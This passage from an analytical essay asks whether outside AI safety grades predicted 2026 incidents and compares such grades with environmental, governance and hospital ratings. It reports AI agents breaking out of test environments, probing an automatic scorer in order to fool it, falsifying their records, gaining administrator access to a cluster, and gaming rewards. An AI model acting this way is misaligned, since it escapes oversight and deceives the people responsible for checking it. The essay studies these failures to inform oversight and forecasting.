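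| Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence around its hacking tests | Anthropic's staff, had they checked | None that asks about it directly |
| Claude sometimes took harmful actions to complete a narrow task | The public, from system cards | Tests for dangerous capabilities |

The index does fairly well on internal monitoring. Both companies got a D+ in the existential safety domain, which includes that indicator. But the domain also covers strategy and research, so readers could not have taken the grade as a specific warning about monitoring. The Future of Life Institute also urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff began using a model widely. This recommendation identified the right part of the company, although the failure occurred in the evaluations themselves.

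The risk assessment grades look worse in light of later events. OpenAI scored highest in that domain partly because it ran a broader set of tests, and the institute praised Anthropic's strong elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, often by removing safeguards and letting it work on a problem for a long time, which also makes a hacking test more dangerous to run. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

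The institute's definitions of its six risk assessment indicators don't cover whether a company can run its tests safely, so a company could have improved its grade by running more of the kind of test that went wrong. Anthropic now asks that, before each evaluation, its testing partners verify that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. These practices would make a reasonable new indicator. An assessor could ask companies to publish the date and result of their last escape test without revealing how the environment works.

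The models' behaviour was less surprising than the gaps in the controls around them. Anthropic says it had already described both of the main behaviours behind its incidents in system cards: a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. METR recalls in its investigation that its Frontier Risk Report, published two weeks before the cut-off, also found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. A forecaster who knew this, and knew that companies test models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, might have expected an escape somewhere but could hardly have predicted the company or the month.

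### Did the grades fail?

The disclosed incidents came from the four companies that the index graded highest, out of nine. Four companies can be chosen from nine in 126 ways, so the chance of picking exactly the top four at random is less than 1%. The link between grades and disclosed incidents is probably real, but it does not mean that the better-graded companies are more careless.

Their models are generally more capable, and a weaker model may never find a way out of a badly sealed environment. They probably also run more tests. Suppose company A runs 150,000 hacking tests a year and a model escapes in one of every 50,000, while company B runs 5,000 and a model escapes in one of every 10,000. Company A is five times safer per test but can expect three escapes a year, while company B can expect an average of half an escape and has a 61% chance of none.

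The number of reported incidents also depends on whether companies detect and disclose them. Anthropic's public record was clean until late July, and would have stayed clean if the company had not reviewed its old tests. Companies with lower grades may have had similar incidents without finding them.

Companies could make the counts more comparable by also publishing how many runs they reviewed. Anthropic's figures work out to about one bad run in 23,500. If a lower-graded company reviewed as many runs of similar tests and found no bad ones, that would be evidence in its favour, though its models might just be less capable.

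Even Anthropic, which ranked first in the index, got only a C+, and reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". A high rank therefore didn't mean that a company was safe, and serious failures at companies with such grades hardly contradict the index. The failures would have been much stronger evidence against the index if it had given Anthropic and OpenAI an A.

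The incidents offer weak support for ranking Anthropic above OpenAI. Anthropic found six runs in which models used basic techniques in an environment someone had left open. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents worked together to break out of an environment the company had tried to seal, and agents later gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. But the two companies ran different tests on different models, and luck may have played a part.

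The result also depends heavily on when the checker makes the comparison. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models' behaviour was not the main problem. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. By the end of August, Anthropic attributed its incidents to both an operational security failure and two alignment problems. A checker who relied only on the July account would have judged the models too leniently.

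### Practice that was better than the record

Anthropic's August post also describes precautions from earlier in the year. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

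That last measure is among the things the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess, so the June grade could not have properly reflected it. Moving 150 engineers away from product work is also expensive, and a company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to do it quietly. But Anthropic described these measures while defending itself after an embarrassing summer, and its post includes no outside confirmation. Anthropic also admits that the security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments.

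OpenAI's practice was also better in some respects than its incident suggests. Before July, it was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that went wrong. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how effective the monitoring is, because OpenAI improved it after the incident using what the incident had taught the company.

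OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. In a later test, the company found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If this is right, the incident is stronger evidence about how safely OpenAI runs internal tests than about the products it sells, and it should change estimates of the risk from unreleased models more than estimates of the risk from ChatGPT.

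These examples show that the test is biased toward finding bad practice, because an incident can force a company to reveal it and nothing similar brings out good practice. The public usually hears about successful precautions only if the company chooses to describe them, often when it is under criticism. The checker should therefore deliberately look for such precautions and give more credit to those an outsider has confirmed.

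### What outsiders learned from inside

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate part of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

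METR's access led it to interpret the attack differently from OpenAI. OpenAI writes that agents looking for solutions online were a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's account also mentions the scorer, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. But the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that could already produce them.

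The amount of access also affected what METR found. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, and first gave METR about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its report. For instance, the investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but learned on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

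Even so, the investigation omits much that matters for assessing OpenAI's safety practices. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that the report notes any important removals. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The facts that matter most for judging the June grade, such as the warning in late May and the missing monitors, therefore come only from OpenAI. They are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes.

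The investigators also relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records. The model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They found that about 7% of the records contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases they found were small experiments. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and should include checking whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR had six days at OpenAI, and its investigation did not cover the remedies.

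METR also acknowledges that it wanted other companies to keep inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating the text, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission to return will feel similar pressure.

Outsiders had also found weaknesses at Anthropic before the June cut-off. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. An assessor could have used this both as evidence of a weakness and as a sign that Anthropic was willing to let people look for weaknesses. But the failure that came to light in July was in a partner's test environment, and access helps investigators find problems only in the systems they are allowed to examine and think to examine.

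### Levels of assurance and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits in which independent experts use non-public information to verify a company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
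|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
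| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this table's standards, METR saw far more detail at OpenAI than AAL-1 requires, but its work fell short of AAL-2 in breadth and in independence from what the company provided. An AAL-1 audit might well have missed the summer's incidents, because the weakness lay in how the companies ran their tests rather than in a product. AAL-2 auditors would have had more reason to ask who checks a partner's test environment.

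An audit can also go out of date quickly. An auditor who approved OpenAI's test environments in April 2026 would have finished before the agents first used them to communicate. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about containment could lapse whenever a company starts testing a significantly more capable model. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or audit AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing as well as experience of it.

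Embedded evaluators could reduce the delay, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them. An evaluator who regularly saw internal incident reports might have learned in late May that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. She might have missed the significance, as others did, but there would have been one more chance to alert someone who could stop the tests. She would need to receive such reports without requesting them, because she wouldn't know to ask about incidents she hadn't heard of. The public would also need a rule on when she can publish. An evaluator who works alongside the company's staff for months may feel even more pressure to be tactful than METR did in six days.

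### What the laws open to view

Disclosure laws will provide some inside facts without depending on a company's invitation, but many of these facts go only to officials. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must also send a state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them. The public cannot request these incident reports. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of them each year, but this will be of little use for grading a particular company.

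It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July attack under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records during a test designed to measure hacking, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that meets the definition.

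The European Union's Code of Practice goes further for companies that sign its chapter on safety and security. They agree to give the EU's AI Office a risk report on each of their most advanced models before selling it in Europe, to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. Here too the public gets less information than officials do, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

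An assessor can still use such rules by checking whether a company has published everything required by SB 53, the European code or SB 315, an Illinois state law. If it hasn't, it has breached a duty. For duties that don't require publication, officials could confirm, without revealing the contents, that a company has filed its reports. But no law or official can make a company report an incident it hasn't detected, and Anthropic's went undetected for up to three months.

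### Using a few audits to correct public scores

Audits of a few companies could also improve estimates for the others. An assessor who finds no public evidence of a practice has to guess how often companies that have it don't disclose it, and audits would let her count instead. Suppose auditors examine five companies and find that four have a programme to detect insider threats, but only one of the four has disclosed it. The fifth has none and claims none. Of the four companies that disclosed no programme, three therefore have one, so the assessor could give an unaudited company that has also disclosed none a 75% chance of having one.

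Four companies are a small sample. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the true share, three out of four implies a 90% range of 34% to 92%. That range is wide, but it excludes zero, which many assessors would enter.

An assessor can correct whole scores in a similar way. Suppose auditors find 24 safety measures in place at three companies, and the public record showed 12 of them. Another company has public evidence for three of the ten measures on the assessor's list. If it also publicly documents half of its measures, it probably has six in place. If it documents 90%, it has only about three, and if it documents 30%, it has all ten. The correction is therefore reliable only if audited and unaudited companies are equally open.

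That assumption is doubtful if companies volunteer. A company with good practices and poor documents has the most to gain from an audit, while one with bad practices has reason to refuse. If only a quarter of the silent companies that refuse audits have an insider-threat programme, the estimate of 75% will be three times the true figure for that group. A regulator could avoid this by choosing at random which companies to audit, or by auditing all of them. The White House's 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors might help with American developers, but outsiders probably still won't know how well DeepSeek's public record reflects its practices.

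The correction also becomes less accurate over time. Once companies know which practices auditors look for, they may publish more about them, and a ratio measured in 2026 would then make their 2027 scores too high. The correction also accounts only for what the auditors examined. If they had audited every leading company in the spring of 2026 without looking at the test environments, the corrected scores would still not have helped anyone foresee what happened in July.

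## What tests of similar ratings in other industries found

AI safety grades are too few and too recent for anyone to know whether they predict much. Outside raters in other industries have graded polluters, company boards and hospitals for longer and in far larger numbers, and researchers have compared their ratings with spills, lawsuits and deaths. These raters also work largely from documents and what organisations say about themselves, so their record gives some idea of what to expect from AI assessments.

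### Environmental ratings and later pollution

The research firm KLD (Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini) sold environmental ratings to investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. It gave each company yes-or-no marks on seven strengths, such as a strong pollution prevention programme, and seven concerns, such as substantial emissions. *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, working paper 2007, journal article 2009) compared the marks with official records of toxic emissions, fines, major spills and refused permits for 588 large American companies from 1991 to 2003.

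KLD's concern ratings summarised companies' past records fairly well. KLD had flagged 81% of the companies in the top 3% for total emissions, but only 53% of those in the top 3% for emissions per dollar of sales. For fines, the figures were 68% and 49%. KLD therefore missed about half of the worst companies relative to sales, although the data were public.

The concerns also predicted later harm. Between two similar companies, the one with an extra concern had nearly three times the emissions in figures published two years later, mostly because heavy polluters tend to stay heavy polluters. Once the researchers accounted for earlier emissions, an extra concern went with 33% higher emissions. In the same kind of comparison, fines were 50% higher and a major spill was 15% more likely.

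KLD's strengths, taken together, predicted none of these outcomes. Companies credited with a strength in pollution prevention did slightly better on emissions, fines and spills, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns. Many academics subtract concerns from strengths to get a single score, so a company with five of each and a company with one of each both score zero.

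Chatterji and colleagues then measured how much KLD added to what an investor could find out without it. The calendar year and a company's industry, size and emissions in the two previous years explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 KLD marks raised this to 83.2%. The same factors with KLD's marks but without the earlier emissions explained 74.5%. An investor who could look up past emissions would have gained almost nothing from KLD's judgement of how well managers were preparing for the future.

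The study may understate the accuracy of KLD's strength ratings, because it counted only harms and would have missed the benefits of a cleaner product that earned a company its strengths. It also left out foreign factories and suppliers, which could have made KLD's ratings look either more or less accurate than they were.

Past conduct may be a weaker guide to future conduct for AI companies. A factory that pollutes this year will probably use much the same equipment next year, while an AI company may replace its main model within months. Assessors also have no public register of AI near misses to consult for last year's figure.

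Even a rating that predicts little can influence the companies it covers. In *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel studied what happened when KLD extended its ratings to more companies. Companies with poor first ratings later improved more than others, according to a summary of the study by Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch site on sustainable business. Some of that improvement could be poor performers drifting back towards the average, but the finding is consistent with Max Tegmark's claim that the AI Safety Index influences discussions inside companies.

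### Ratings of company boards

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, several firms sold ratings of corporate governance, meaning how well a company's board and rules keep its managers in check. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), claimed that its ratings could have helped some investors avoid the huge losses of that period. In *Rating the Ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) checked four firms' ratings from the end of 2005 against later outcomes, including class-action lawsuits, profits, share returns and restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published). The samples ranged from 1,565 to 6,714 companies, depending on the rating.

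If all four firms had measured the same quality well, their ratings would have agreed. The ratings from ISS and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) had a correlation of 0.48, but the correlations for the other five pairs were close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.08.

ISS's rating had virtually no ability to predict later outcomes. GMI's did best on restatements. The test of GMI's rating started with a model that used only financial data, such as a company's size and debt, to flag companies with at least a 10% chance of a restatement. GMI's rating was then added to the model. Of the 1,489 companies in this test, 108 issued restatements.

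| Information used | Companies flagged | Flagged companies that restated | Restating companies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial data | 98 | 11 | 97 |
| Financial data and GMI's rating | 240 | 28 | 80 |

With GMI's rating, the model caught 17 more restatements but raised 125 more false alarms. About 12% of the companies it flagged went on to restate, compared with 11% without the rating. This is a slight improvement, because flagging more companies usually lowers the share that go on to restate. But predicting that no company would restate would have been right about 93% of the time, while the model with GMI's rating was right 80% of the time. Whether the rating is useful depends on how much worse it is to miss a restatement than to raise a false alarm, and the same tradeoff applies to forecasting rare AI incidents.

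The fourth firm, Audit Integrity, had the best results overall. It mainly searched companies' accounts for patterns typical of fraud. Shares of companies in its lowest-rated tenth returned about 0.86 percentage points a month less than a standard model predicted. Shares in the highest-rated tenth did not clearly return more than predicted. ISS used filings and company surveys, and relied more on formal arrangements such as who sits on the board and how hard the company is to take over. An assessor who scores AI companies on their safety frameworks and governance rules has evidence more like ISS's than Audit Integrity's.

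ISS's ratings also changed when governance probably had not. Companies seldom change their takeover defences, and The Corporate Library's scores for these defences in 2005 had a correlation of 0.94 with its scores in 2006. For ISS's scores, the correlation was 0.25. Daines and colleagues suspect that ISS had changed its model. ISS also seems to have made little use of its own ratings when advising shareholders how to vote.

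The journal version, published in 2010, concludes that the ratings do not give shareholders useful information. In Gwynne's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, Ian Gow, one of the researchers, tells the rating firms' clients, "Don't pay for this stuff." That may be too harsh on Audit Integrity. The study also covers only one year's ratings, and restatements are an imperfect sign of bad governance, since a company without any controls to detect errors in its accounts might never restate them. Incident counts at AI companies have the same weakness.

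### Hospitals that grade themselves

The Leapfrog Group, a consortium of American employers that buy health care, asks hospitals which recommended safety practices they have adopted. Hospitals answer voluntarily and score points for the practices they report, much as AI companies do when they return the Future of Life Institute's survey.

Researchers first compared these scores with deaths among inpatients at 155 hospitals in 2005 and found no link. Leah Binder defended Leapfrog on HealthBlawg (2009), arguing that the sample was small, that the practices were very new in 2005 and that they made up only 15% of the total in Leapfrog's programme for rewarding hospitals. She said the rest came from measures linked to mortality rates.

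Later tests weaken the argument about newness. *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery* used the 2007 survey and the records of more than 46,000 patients who had heart bypass surgery, a hip replacement or a repair of the main abdominal artery. After adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals, it found an odds ratio of 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.999 to 1.001), meaning that higher scores were not associated with more or fewer deaths. If the ratio is for a one-point difference in score, as is usual, even this narrow interval means that a hospital 100 points ahead could have odds of death between 10% lower (0.999^100 = 0.90) and 11% higher (1.001^100 = 1.11).

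Glance, Dick and Osler, in *Relationship between Leapfrog Safe Practices Survey and outcomes in trauma*, also found essentially no relationship, this time for badly injured patients. Their sample was 42,417 patients at 58 trauma centres, according to Socha (2011) in *Outcomes in Trauma Centers and Leapfrog Safe Practices Survey*.

The practices themselves may still save lives. Hospitals might report practices that staff don't follow in reality, or nearly all hospitals might claim the same practices, leaving little difference to measure. Smith, Reichert and colleagues (2017), in *Dissecting Leapfrog*, found signs of the second problem. The voluntary scores were skewed towards the top and had little association with the results that hospitals must report to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

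Leapfrog also publishes an overall safety grade from A to F, which includes the practice score if the hospital has supplied one. Smith and colleagues calculated how the grades of 1,080 hospitals that had not supplied a practice score would change if the hospitals received various practice scores.

| Practice score assumed for a silent hospital | Effect on the overall grade |
|---|---|
| First percentile | 98% of hospitals fall by at least one letter |
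| Tenth percentile | 54% fall by at least one letter |
| Median | 49% rise by at least one letter |
| Highest | 54% rise by at least one letter |

The median score helped almost as many hospitals as the highest one, because so many hospitals gave themselves high scores. A hospital that honestly reported weak practices would often have scored better by saying nothing. Michigan Medicine's *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades* quotes Smith's complaint that the method penalises hospitals for admitting to anything less than perfection. AI assessments usually penalise silence more heavily. But if companies learn to answer every survey question favourably, their scores will also cluster near the top and be little help in identifying the safer companies.

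Leapfrog's overall grade seems to track patient outcomes better than its practice score does. Gonzalez and Ghaferi (2014), in *Hospital safety scores*, linked the grades to Medicare records and found that the few hospitals with a D or an F had worse outcomes, including more deaths, while hospitals with an A, B or C hardly differed from one another. Leapfrog based half of the grade on outcomes, such as infections that patients caught in hospital, so the grade partly reflected harm that had already happened.

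### Why raters disagree

Investors also buy ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters together. MIT Sloan reports that the ratings of five prominent agencies had an average correlation of 0.61. If the agencies all measured the same thing and differed only through independent random errors, an investor could largely solve the problem by averaging. For *k* ratings with an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of their average would be:

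*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With five ratings and a correlation of 0.61, this is 3.05 / 3.44, or about 0.89. But the agencies do not all measure the same thing. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted the indicators of six agencies into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both grade the treatment of workers, but one might count lawsuits and the other staff turnover.
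- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might grade lobbying while another ignores it.
- Weight accounted for 6%. Two agencies might grade the same categories in the same way but disagree about how much each should count.

Assessors who argue at length about weights may therefore be focusing on the smallest part of the problem. Weights may matter more in AI safety, where Google DeepMind and Meta score closely enough that changing the weights can reverse their order. Still, the result suggests that AI assessors should first compare how they measure the same practice. More disclosure would help when raters have had to guess, but it could also give them more material to interpret differently.

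Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, because its reviewers can grade one company in several domains. A reviewer who admires Anthropic's research may read its whistleblowing policy more generously. This might partly explain why removing a domain from the index hardly changes the ranking.

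Ratings can be informative even when agencies disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) treat ESG scores as noisy measurements and find that they still contain useful information, especially about share returns. They oppose requiring all agencies to use one standard method, because this would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

Hospital raters disagree about which hospitals are best. *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion* (Austin, Jha and Romano, 2015) compared four national rating systems. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?*, only 10% of the 844 hospitals that one system rated highly got a high rating from any of the others, and no hospital got one from all four. Some hospitals were among the best in one system and the worst in another.

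Johns Hopkins Medicine (2015) attributes the confusion to the systems' different methods and aims. Some grade hospitals on safety practices, for example, while others use patients' experiences or a hospital's reputation. NEJM Journal Watch adds that U.S. News favoured major teaching hospitals and Consumer Reports favoured small ones. A patient who needs heart surgery and one worried about infections might reasonably use different ratings, but both ratings will be labelled "best hospitals".

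Experts later graded the hospital rating systems themselves. Advisory Board (2019) reports that they gave U.S. News a B, the federal government's star ratings a C, Leapfrog a C- and Healthgrades a D+. One problem with all four was that they relied on limited data.

### How far these results apply to AI companies

Researchers could test these ratings because they had many organisations, measurable harms and, often, laws that made someone record them.

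| Ratings | Sample | Outcomes | Where the outcome data came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD | 588 companies | Emissions, fines, spills | Reports to regulators and their records |
| Governance ratings | 1,565 to 6,714 companies | Restatements, lawsuits, profits, returns | Company filings, lawsuit records, share prices |
| Leapfrog practice scores | 58 trauma centres and 155 hospitals in two of the tests | Deaths | Patient records |
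| AI Safety Index | Nine companies | None agreed | Mostly voluntary disclosure and journalism |

There are too few AI companies for a similar test. Suppose 4% of well-graded companies and 8% of badly graded ones have a serious incident each year. These rates are invented, but they are close to those for lawsuits and restatements. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 550 company-years in each group, or 1,100 in total. With nine companies, that would take more than 120 years. If the rates were 20% and 40%, the test would need about 160 company-years in total, or 18 years. These figures assume that incidents are independent and that the groups are equal in size.

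A test of AI grades would therefore have to use more frequent events, such as models leaving a test environment or outsiders getting past a safeguard. Companies would need to define and count these events in the same way and report how many tests they ran. Even then, a grade that predicted minor escapes might not predict a catastrophe. The studies of other industries have this limitation too, since a company's fines may be a poor guide to its risk of a disaster larger than any it has had.

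### Past conduct, stated policy and low grades

Chatterji and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that past conduct predicts better than an assessor's view of management, because they tested KLD's measures of both on the same companies. The other results support this less directly. Audit Integrity's analysis of accounts predicted more than ISS's checklist of formal arrangements, and Leapfrog's overall grade, which includes outcomes, did better than hospitals' reports of their own practices. None of these studies tested whether an AI company's past incidents predict its future ones better than its safety framework does.

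The evidence on expert judgement is mixed. Chatterji and colleagues cite a large body of research in which simple rules based on objective facts did better than experts who added their own impressions. But among the governance ratings, The Corporate Library's, which relied on its analysts' judgement, did somewhat better than ISS's, which used a statistical model. How well a rule works also depends on the facts it uses, and AI assessors have few objective facts about outcomes.

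Low marks were more informative than high ones in three of these cases. KLD's concerns predicted harm, but its strengths did not. Hospitals that Leapfrog graded D or F had worse outcomes, while the rest were much alike. Companies in Audit Integrity's lowest tenth did badly, while those in its highest tenth were unremarkable. An F on the AI Safety Index may be a weaker warning than a KLD concern, because KLD's concerns were largely based on recorded pollution and fines, whereas an AI company can get an F mainly because it publishes little. An F therefore deserves more weight when it is based on documented harm than when it is based on missing information.

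## Using an outside assessment in a forecast

A forecaster estimating how likely an AI company is to keep a promise, or to have a serious safety failure within a year, should start with how often such promises are kept or such failures happen. This is the outside view in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. She should then use the company's grade to adjust that rate, often by only a few percentage points.

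### Choosing a base rate

Forecasters start with a base rate, which they take from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. For a new promise by an AI company, the obvious reference class is earlier promises by AI companies, but companies have kept some kinds of promises much more often than others.

AI companies have a middling record of keeping promises to publish. In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published safety framework, while 20 had promised one through the Seoul commitments, so about 60% had delivered. For the White House promises, Wang and colleagues found public evidence on 53% of their indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, so a forecaster should start with a higher probability for Google, which is a member, than for Adobe, which isn't. For whether a company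 will publish evidence of how it protects its model weights, she should start near 17%.

Promises that could cost a company sales have done worse. OpenAI once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune reports that the 2025 version of its framework left room to release even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened comparable promises, so none of the four has kept its original one intact. Laplace's rule, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *k* promises kept out of *n*, the estimate is:

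(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 17%

This is probably too pessimistic, because these four promises attracted attention when the companies weakened them. The count omits promises that nobody had reason to revisit.

The count also depends on what it means to break a promise. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts*, a post that proposes forecasting questions, counts a company as reneging if it formally retracts or weakens a commitment. By that definition, Anthropic reneged in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise its framework and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both accounts can be true. A forecaster has to use the question's definition and recount the cases in her reference class to match.

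She also has to adjust the failure rate to the period her forecast covers. If 40% of promises of a certain kind fail within two years, and the risk is the same each year, the chance of failure in one year is 1 − √0.6, or about 23%.

Voluntary pledges in other industries would give a forecaster many more cases, and some are old enough for the outcome to be clear. But most AI safety promises don't include a number that someone can check, as a pledge to cut emissions by a fifth does. Accident records from chemical plants or nuclear power stations are useful because inspectors investigate serious accidents whether or not the operator wants them to. However, those plants change slowly, and their accident rates reflect decades of regulation that AI companies have not had.

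The choice of reference class matters even more for safety failures. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index disclosed or confirmed in summer 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems without permission, which is 44% in one year. If the nine had no such incidents in the two years before, the rate falls to 4 in 27 company-years, or 15% a year. The four cases are also not fully independent, since Anthropic found its incidents after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If "serious" means something like a major industrial accident, the right starting figure might be 2% or less.

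### Pulling an unusual score towards the average

A company with an unusually high score has probably had some luck, such as a lenient reviewer or a search that happened to find every document. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the score towards the average:

estimate = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

Reliability here is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in whatever the score measures. If the mean is 50, the company scores 80 and the reliability is 0.5, the estimate is 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. With a reliability of 0.9 it would be 77, and with 0.2, 56.

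A company's score should be shrunk toward the mean for similar companies. If large, established developers average 70 on the same scale, a score of 80 for one of them should shrink to 75 rather than 65.

For the AI Safety Index, a rough indication of reliability is how closely one edition's scores match the next. Across the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, the correlation is 0.96. Used as the reliability, this would barely change Anthropic's score, from 2.66 to 2.61. But the figure is so high mainly because both editions put the same three companies far ahead. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.14. Those five averaged 0.84 in summer 2026, so Meta's 1.32 would shrink to:

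0.84 + 0.14 × (1.32 − 0.84) = 0.91

Neither correlation is a good estimate. Five companies is a very small sample, their winter scores were within 0.19 points of one another, and some of the companies may really have changed. The higher correlation may also be inflated, because the same institute collected the evidence both times and many of its reviewers will have kept the same opinions. Still, a forecaster can reasonably accept the gap between the top three and the rest as real while doubting Meta's lead over Z.ai.

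Shrinkage corrects only for random error. A score that mostly measures disclosure can be very reliable, and shrinking it gives a better estimate of disclosure. To estimate practice, the forecaster needs *v*, the correlation between the score and actual practice. A company two standard deviations above average on the score should be 2*v* standard deviations above average in practice, or 0.6 if *v* is 0.3. Random error also limits *v*, which cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.5 therefore has a correlation with practice of at most 0.71, and probably much less. Nobody has measured *v* for AI companies, because that would require inspecting the practices of many of them.

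### From a grade to a probability

The forecaster still has to turn the grade into a change in probability. Suppose she starts with a 30% chance that a company will have a serious failure within a year, and the company has a good grade. She needs to know how common good grades are among companies that go on to fail and among those that don't. If 40% of the first group and 50% of the second have good grades, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8.

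Out of 100 such companies, 30 will fail, and 12 of those have a good grade. Of the 70 that will not fail, 35 have one. So 12 of the 47 companies with a good grade will fail, or about 26%. The same calculation in odds is shorter:

(30 / 70) × 0.8 = 0.343, and 0.343 / 1.343 = 26%

The next table applies the same ratio to the three starting points for a safety failure. The last one is invented.

| Starting point | Before the grade | After a good grade |
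|---|---|---|
| Four of nine companies in 2026 | 44% | 39% |
| The same four incidents spread over three years | 15% | 12% |
| A rate for major industrial accidents | 2% | 1.6% |

The grade changes the forecast by at most five points, while the choice of reference class changes it by more than 40. So two forecasters who disagree about a company's risk may, without noticing, be disagreeing about what counts as "serious".

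Nobody has estimated the likelihood ratio for AI grades, but 0.8 is a plausible guess. In the study of corporate governance ratings by Daines and colleagues, the model that used GMI's rating did not flag 80 of the 108 companies that later corrected their accounts, or 1,169 of the 1,381 that did not. The ratio for an unflagged company is therefore 0.88, and that result is partly due to the financial data in the model. A forecaster who cuts a risk from 30% to 10% because of a good grade is using a ratio of about 0.26, which would need much better evidence than anyone has.

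The ratio can even exceed 1, for example in a forecast of whether a company will disclose an incident. Companies with good grades may have stronger models, test more and be more open, all of which make a disclosure more likely. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the 30% to 39%.

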